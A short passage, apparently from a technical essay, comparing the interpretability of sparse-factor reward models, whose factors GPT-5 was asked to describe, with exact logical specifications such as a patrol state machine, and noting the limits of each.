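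Duan and colleagues' sparse factors make the rewards somewhat easier to inspect. A developer can see which factors gave one answer a higher score than another, and which have weights too close to zero to matter much. To find out what the factors mean, the researchers asked GPT-5 to describe the answers associated with the most important ones. Its descriptions are hypotheses that still need testing. By contrast, each transition in the patrol machine has an exact condition, and anyone can follow a recorded sequence through the machine by hand.

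A reward model, however, does not need named propositions, and it can score an answer that no rater has seen. The logical methods in earlier sections cannot start without a complete list of the relevant events, and nobody has such a list for ordinary text.
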